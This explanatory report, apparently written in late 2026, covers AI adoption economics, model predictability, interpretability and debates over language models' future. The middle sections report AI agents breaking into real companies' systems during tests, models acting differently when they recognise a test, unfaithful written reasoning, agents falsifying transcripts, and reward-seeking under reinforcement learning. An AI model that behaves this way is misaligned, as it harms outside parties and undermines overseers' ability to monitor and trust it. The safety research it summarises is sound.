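| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |

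About 30% of employees who use AI use it every day. In the last row, 37% of McKinsey's companies report an effect on profit, which is higher than the share of all US businesses that use AI in the Census figures. The two sources therefore describe different groups of companies, and the 37% is probably too high for businesses in general. It also includes companies where the effect was tiny.

Company profits don't include all the benefits of generative AI. Someone who gets free help with a tax form is better off, for example, but that benefit won't appear in any company's accounts. Economists call the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it consumer surplus. Stanford HAI's report estimates that generative AI provided $172 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States by early 2026, or about $500 per resident.

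### Are the models or the organisations holding things back?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In their view, a company that buys a much better model still has to redesign jobs, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and the better model doesn't speed up that work.

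Hong and colleagues put more of the blame on the models' shortcomings. When work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix what falls short, so it saves less time than the score suggests. They argue that as models reach the standard for more tasks, people will hand those tasks over and the economic impact will grow.

McKinsey's 37% was unchanged from its previous survey, despite large improvements in the models. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view but doesn't rule out the other view. If a model improves from meeting half of the requirements to meeting two-thirds, a company still can't use the result without checking it, and its profits might hardly change until it can.

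A sudden jump in the whole economy seems unlikely even if Hong and colleagues are right. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI performed over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that models had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. If that continues, tasks will probably cross the threshold a few at a time.

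Epoch's experience supports the case that capability matters. Epoch studies AI, wanted to automate its work and knew how to set up the models, yet it could hand over only part of one step. When Fable 5.1 became good enough at charts, Epoch changed its routine within months. Larger companies would presumably take longer. Software development looks more like what Kapoor and colleagues describe, because the models already produce far more code than companies turn into products. Better models could also help review the code, but a company would first have to trust them enough to let people stop checking it.

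Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. On the most plausible reading of the evidence, organisations are now the main constraint in much of programming, while the models are still the main constraint in work that depends on judgement. High adoption among computing firms doesn't show which constraint matters more, since those firms may adapt faster or just have more work that suits the models.

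Price is a third constraint. Kan and colleagues say that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. On the RLI, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project is worth about $600. Most attempts probably cost less than the cap, but someone would also have to sort the good results from the bad. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $950 would drop to about $73 in a year, so a client might try AI first even if the models didn't improve.

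### The comparison with electric factories

The best-known argument for patience comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, when electric motors supplied a little more than half of that power.

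A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many early users of electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but changed little. The bigger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build cheaper single-storey factories. But they had little reason to tear down buildings that still worked, so the change took decades.

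A software company that adds AI but changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Its programmers write code faster, but the code goes through the same review and release process as before. If the comparison holds, weak economic figures four years after ChatGPT appeared are unsurprising, though this doesn't prove that the gains will come.

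There are also good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Factories needed new wiring, motors and often buildings, whereas most office workers already have everything they need to use a language model. Stewart reports that the cost of AI is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. An agent that can use ordinary software can also sometimes do a job without the company changing its systems.

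But some work habits change slowly even when no buildings need to change. Junior staff often learn a profession by doing its routine tasks, as Transformer points out, so a firm that automates those tasks needs another way to train its future experts. Mollick notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, and the rest may involve other people or physical work.

The comparison with electric motors fits least well where the obstacle is the models' own errors. Motors worked from the start, and factory owners mainly had to learn how to organise work around them. A company that reorganises around AI today has to allow for tasks the models still get wrong, and those tasks may change with the next release.

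## How well do their developers understand and predict them?

Developers can forecast a new model's average loss quite accurately before training it, but they have to train and test the model to find out which skills and habits it will have. Researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into plain English, but they still can't explain most of what a model does.

### Why abilities come to light only in testing

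Developers understand a language model less well than engineers understand a bridge. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry by knowing how strong steel is and what each beam is for. A model's developers choose the network design, the training data and the scoring rules, but a training program sets the billions of parameters, and nobody gives any of them a particular job. A successful test of a model is also weaker evidence about similar cases. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 39, but a model may succeed at a task and then fail when someone rephrases the instructions.

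Predictions are most accurate for averages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Scores on broad indexes also follow fairly regular trends. The record ECI score of November 2026 fell just inside the range implied by Epoch AI's trend.

A model's average loss may barely change when it learns a new skill. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and that learning it raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.000022. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been falling by 0.156 a year, about 7,000 times as much, so nobody could tell from the average whether a model had learned that skill. An index can also hide changes, as it did when GPT-6.2 Sol got worse at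 questions about code.

Testing can also miss abilities. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that creators and users routinely discovered new abilities in a large model even years after its training (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). This still happens. OpenAI found that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers have also failed to predict more serious behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to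 complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both of the models' tendencies in earlier reports but did not foresee where they would lead. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident and replayed it for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much their behaviour outside tests has improved. Anthropic has since improved its containment and monitoring, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its strongest models.

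### What does reinforcement learning teach?

Researchers have no scaling law for reinforcement learning as well tested as the one for pretraining loss. They also disagree about some of its basic side effects. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations if it followed training on worked examples, and another in which it often increased them even after such training.

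Progress on the trained task may be easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the parameters of eight models changed under seven training algorithms. A single direction of change accounted for more than 99% of the gain in reasoning, and the parameters moved along it at a nearly steady rate. The researchers could therefore stop training early and extrapolate the rest of the run, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This helps a developer estimate how good a model will get at the problems it is trained on, but not what other behaviours it will develop.

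Another theory, presented in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), predicts that training moves in sudden steps from simple strategies that score badly to complex ones that score well. The researchers saw such steps when training a system in a small simulated grid world, which is very different from training a language model.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so developers may not notice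 the problem until the grader rewards something else.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a simpler model to show why variety could have this effect. The core of that model resembles an equation from evolutionary biology:

rate of change of q = a × q × (1 − q) × (R₁ − R₀),

where q is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, a is a learning speed, and R₁ and R₀ are the average scores with and without such reasoning. While the gap between the scores stays the same, the odds of reward-seeking keep multiplying by the same factor. But the model is also learning to do each task directly, and once it can do so just as well, the gap closes and reward-seeking stops spreading.

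Suppose that reward-seeking starts in one attempt in a million and its odds double at each stage of training. If direct skills catch up after 10 stages, reward-seeking reaches only about one attempt in 1,000, however long training continues. If the developer instead uses twice as many kinds of task, each gets half as much practice. Direct skills then need 20 stages to catch up, and by then reward-seeking appears in about half of all attempts. This assumes that reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks and that direct skills don't carry over at all.

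According to the post, many of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that attempts divide cleanly into those with reward-seeking and those without. A commenter added that the post's model leaves out the effort of learning to reason about the grader, which might not be worthwhile.

Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is less capable and probably had far less reinforcement learning, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest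 that training with verifiable rewards doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Developers can use current theories to predict whether a habit is likely to become more or less common under given conditions, but they can't yet calculate how common it will be in the next model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network mean. They can record every one of these numbers, at least at the companies that own the models. But in late 2025 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, still said of the models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

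Much of the early work looked at neurons, the units inside each layer that respond to patterns. Some responded to seemingly unrelated patterns, such as one in an image model that reacted to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars. Researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

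Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools worked better when his team already knew what concept it was looking for. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering.

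One of Nanda's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted one from the other. The difference gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being in a test. Suppressing it seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could test its behaviour properly. They did this without knowing how the rest of the network worked.

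*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces explanations anyone can read. It uses two copies of a model. The first turns a vector of internal activity into an English description, and the second is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards a close match, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

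The reward doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In a separate experiment, AI agents with the tool were better than the alternatives at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

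Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction much as Google DeepMind's did. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

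Some researchers are still pursuing the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. After he made ordinary changes to the design of an old image model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none that were. He thinks neurons that seem to detect several things usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

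In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2–4% are unexplained. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable. He acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how more than a million neurons combine to produce an answer.

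Researchers can also easily find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results suggesting that the fish was responding to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against alternatives, as in other sciences.

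Practical tests are one safeguard. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained for the job. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who only asked the model questions could have missed this.

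### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

It can be unclear whether the steps a reasoning model writes out produced its answer or justify an answer it had already reached. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists this among the questions that people overseeing AI would ideally be able to get trustworthy answers to.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions to see whether models would mention them in their written reasoning. When a hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Hu and colleagues also describe evidence that models rarely change an answer when they reconsider it, which suggests that some of the written checking has little effect on the result.

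Newer models may need to write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Written reasoning is still useful for catching bad behaviour, because a model has to write down intermediate steps when a task is too hard to do internally. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For now, a suspicious passage is good evidence of a problem, but an innocent-looking transcript is much weaker evidence that there is none. If models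 keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down, developers will depend more on tools that read the models' internal activity.

### Did steam engines wait for thermodynamics?

This poor understanding is weak evidence that language models are an early technology, because a technology can be widely used and do valuable work before its science matures. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented his major improvement in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. By then steam engines were pumping out mines, driving mills and pulling trains.

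Safety didn't depend mainly on that theory either. Boilers kept exploding long after 1850. An explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and American engineers published a national boiler code a decade later. Better materials, standard designs and regular inspections made boilers much safer. Developers can likewise make language models more dependable through testing and monitoring before anyone fully explains how they work.

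But testing is a poorer substitute for understanding with language models than with boilers or engines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes detected that they were being tested, so a model may behave differently in tests than in use. People also keep giving models new tasks, which earlier tests may not have covered. Poor understanding matters little to someone who uses a model to draft letters and reads them before sending, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to give an agent access to its systems without supervision.

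Thermodynamics also gave engineers something that AI developers lack, a way to calculate the ceiling. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 26%. Watt's engines managed only a few percent, so an engineer who knew the formula could tell that the design had a lot of room for improvement, and that hotter steam would raise the limit. Nobody has a comparable formula for the abilities of a language model.

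## Can language models keep advancing, or will another approach have to replace them?

Some of the best-known critics of language models expect them to keep getting better. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote in November 2025 that scaling up the current approach would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Yann LeCun considers the approach a dead end but makes an exception for programming and mathematics. The dispute is mainly about whether the same design can also learn from experience and act in the physical world, or whether that will take a different kind of AI.

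### How much of the design has changed since 2017?

Language models in 2026 still split text into tokens, pass vectors through a stack of layers that use attention, and predict one token at a time. Google's original transformer had one half for reading a sentence and another for writing its translation, and the GPT models kept only the writing half. Most later changes alter parts of the layers or add something around the network.

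Mixture-of-experts models change the design of a layer. Besides attention, an ordinary layer contains a network that processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models replace this network with many, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, about one in 18. Reasoning training and tools don't change the design. The training changes only the values of the parameters, and the tools are ordinary programs that exchange text with the model.

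GPT-6 Astra may have a more unusual design. Shortly before its release in September, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, which sends a token's vector through some of its layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July. It runs its 22 layers twice, so it needs about as much computation as a model with 44 ordinary layers but stores the parameters of only 22. In a 2025 experiment he describes, looping improved multi-step maths but barely changed how much a model could memorise.

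OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Kahn (2026) states in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the network is looped, while Raschka calls this highly likely but unconfirmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Either looping or extra ordinary layers would fit that description.

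Estimates of how much computing power looped models save vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less. A September 2026 study that Raschka summarises made a fairer comparison by keeping compute per token, parameter count and memory needs roughly equal, and found a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute. Since algorithmic efficiency already improves about sixfold a year, such a saving equals two to six weeks of progress at that rate. Raschka credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data.

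Looping could matter more for oversight, because the passes through a loop leave no text for people to read. A model that did most of its thinking this way would hardly be a reasoning model in the present sense. OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that other companies might go further and called for an industry standard.

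### Models of the physical world

According to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun left Meta after 12 years and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion. In April, Brown University (2026) quoted him as calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". On 12 October he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from world models. Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that he compared AI that can prove theorems with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training.

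One of his main arguments is about data. As he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to 115 terabytes. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens used to train a large model take up 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes each, so a small child has already seen as much data as the model has read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. (Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs.)

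The calculation is in bytes, and most of the bytes in video are repetitive. Ordinary software can compress text to perhaps a quarter of its size and video to a hundredth, though the video loses some visual detail. After compression, the child would have about 1 terabyte of data and the model 15 to 22 terabytes. LeCun can answer that repetition is useful because a system can learn only from data that has patterns, but then the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. His conclusion also covers only models trained on text alone, and many current models train on images and video too.

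His argument about prediction is stronger. Suppose a pen balanced on its tip is equally likely to fall left (−1) or right (+1). A system that must make a single guess, and is penalised by the square of its error, does best by guessing 0, which never happens. A system that predicts video frames this way produces a blur. A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Video generators pick one plausible version and fill in the details, many of which are irrelevant to what a robot should do.

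LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, s, turns each frame into a vector, and a predictor, F, estimates the next vector from the current one and an action, a. Training reduces

loss = |F(s(current frame), a) − s(next frame)|².

If the encoder records only whether the pen is standing or lying down, F can predict correctly every time. The loss would also be zero if the encoder gave every frame the same vector, so researchers have to add something to the training that keeps the vectors varied. To plan, the system uses F to predict the results of different sequences of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

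So far the results are modest. LeCun told the RAISE Summit in July that V-JEPA models can spot physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In June 2025, when he was still at Meta, researchers there reported that V-JEPA 2 could guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in unfamiliar labs, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. The model had learned from more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. This is good evidence that learning from video can reduce the need for robot data, but picking up and placing objects is much simpler than running a chemical plant, one of the uses LeCun has in mind.

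LeCun exaggerated when he also said at the summit that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors. Gamble describes vision-language-action models, which turn what a robot sees directly into movements, as the dominant approach in robotics, and developers usually build them on language models. These robotics models have serious limits, since robot data is slow to collect and skills learned on one robot transfer imperfectly to another. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's AMI Labs, has proposed combining them with world models, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026).

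Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, is less dismissive of language models. In her June essay, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she credits them with an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning, but argues that the physical world has a different structure from text. She distinguishes three kinds of world model. Renderers produce convincing pictures, simulators track shapes and forces, and planners choose actions. Renderers are already successful products, while planners were the least developed when she wrote. She predicts that a single model will eventually do all three jobs.

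Li's own work shows that a rival approach can keep much of a language model's design. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that takes text, images, video and 3D scenes, and describes it as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". World Labs released the model on 12 November, according to its *Research & Insights*. If models like Atlas succeed, the data and the output will have changed much more than the underlying network.

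### Experience, novelty, symbols and generalisation

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people, so they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also said they have no real goal that would let them tell a good action from a bad one, though he accepted that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a goal.

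Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that make use of more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and people often cite it in favour of language models. Sutton himself thinks the lesson counts against these models in the long run, because the text they learn from is human knowledge.

In June 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the claim on 3 October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet thought that language models were drawing money and researchers away from other ideas, and that companies had stopped publishing their best work. In December 2024, after seeing o3's results on his first test, he wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. In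 its review of its 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote that reasoning models can reliably automate a task provided that their training covers the necessary knowledge and something checks their answers, conditions people can often do without.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols using explicit rules. The rules of long multiplication, for example, work for numbers of any length, but a network trained on examples tends to get worse as the numbers grow beyond those it has seen. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did much better when they could write and run code. He also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of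 2027. The tasks include turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, which now looks within reach, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

In November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He suggested that developers choose training tasks that resemble benchmarks, so the scores overstate how well the models will do elsewhere. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

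### Can developers add what is missing?

The leading companies mostly expect to extend language models rather than replace them. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and long context windows could provide much of the same benefit. He put the chance of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that companies should push scaling as far as possible. He thought scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and possibly all of it, though he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

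Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make the creative leaps of a human genius, and that AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI made the boldest claims when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived, and that Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Latent Space had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects. Astra often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, checked their work and restarted failed runs, and the testers judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Their judgment is useful evidence about engineering, but the testers chose the projects and OpenAI gave them generous free use.

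Raschka, an independent analyst, expects language models to remain reasoning models for the foreseeable future, still trained with verifiable rewards. Steve Jang, a venture capitalist who has invested in several world-model companies, told O'Brien that he expects many types of model with different designs.

The best argument for extending language models is that it has worked before. GPT-3 couldn't see images, use tools, keep notes or check its own reasoning, and developers added each of these abilities to later models without replacing the transformer. But all of these abilities involve information that can be turned into tokens, and developers could usually score the results. A model that learns a particular factory's routines over several years would be harder to build this way, because there is little existing data and the consequences of a decision may not appear for months.

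### How have the predictions turned out?

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No amount of text will teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about progress, though tools that use symbols have helped |
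| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use this kind of model as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030. The leading products still do |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Far too early for most companies |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Arguably true in mathematics, not shown in most fields |
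| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI says it has the intern |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Scaling will not stall, but something important will be missing | Progress has not stalled. The rest is hard to test |

The critics' worst predictions were that models would never learn something or had already reached a limit. In *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes that language models have proved "far more grounded than critics expected". The companies were mostly right about the direction but too optimistic about the dates, at least for ordinary workplaces. Neither group's record settles the longer-term predictions, especially since "something important" could describe almost any remaining weakness.

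### Do the criticisms still fit today's agents?

LeCun told Gamble that language models have no real ability to search for an answer and "just produce an answer, a token". That describes GPT-3 much better than it describes the agents of 2026. Claude tried 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis that failed, which was a search by any ordinary definition, and GPT-6 Astra checked its own predictions when it played ARC-AGI-3. LeCun also calls written reasoning a very inefficient substitute for searching inside a world model. He may be right, but that is a weaker objection than saying the models can't search, and developers can reduce the inefficiency.

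He also says he cannot understand how anyone could build agents that do not predict the consequences of their actions. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in summer 2026 lend his warning some support. But in the UK institute's replays, the model could often state that attacking would be harmful and still attacked, so a better world model would not necessarily fix the problem.

Reinforcement learning answers part of Sutton's objection, since it gives a model a goal and feedback on its own attempts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with David Silver in April 2025, treats this training as an early example of learning from experience. The rest of his objection stands, because a model's parameters stop changing when its developer releases it. Marcus can fairly count agents that write code and use proof checkers as hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. But a transformer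 still writes the code and proofs, so these hybrids have extended language models instead of replacing them.

Sutskever's criticism is the least outdated, because he was talking about reasoning models from the start. Whether it still holds depends on how well training in mathematics and programming carries over to other work. LeCun now holds a similar position. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said in Seoul that outside maths and software development, AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated. This exception makes sense, since both fields consist of manipulating symbols, but it also means that no further proof or program could count against him. Better tests would be a language-based robot that learns unfamiliar housework, or an agent that makes a discovery in a field where computers can't check the answer.

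### What do other researchers think?

The most widely quoted survey is from the March 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of its 475 respondents were from universities, and just over half were from North America. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

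The survey asked about reaching AGI, not about further improvement, so it doesn't show that most experts think language models have reached their limit, as people sometimes claim. Someone who expects the models to become far more useful, but thinks AGI will require one more breakthrough, could have answered "unlikely". The survey also predates most reasoning models. Anyone who took "current approaches" to mean larger versions of GPT-4 was judging a method that companies have since changed, a shift that the AI100 expert panel also described in 2026. University researchers may also know less than company researchers about unreleased models, though they have less money at stake.

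### Late for one method, early for AI

Gamble asks whether language models might be a "commercially viable local maximum", meaning that a better approach exists but gradual improvements to language models won't lead to it. If LeCun is right, language models are at a late stage, while AI as a whole is still at an early one. Companies could spend years making the models cheaper and more reliable while the next big advance came from a different design. If Amodei is right, language models have yet to produce most of their important results.

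A mixture of the two is more likely than a complete replacement. World Labs has built its world model on a transformer, a researcher at LeCun's own company wants to combine world models with models that use language, and Hassabis expects scaling to be at least part of the answer. Both sides could then claim to have been right, but LeCun's prediction for 2030 offers a test because it is about the central component. If a network trained to predict tokens still provides most of a system's knowledge and plans, language models will have advanced by incorporating the new ideas. They will have been a step toward a different technology if, as LeCun expects, that network only translates between people and another system that does the planning.
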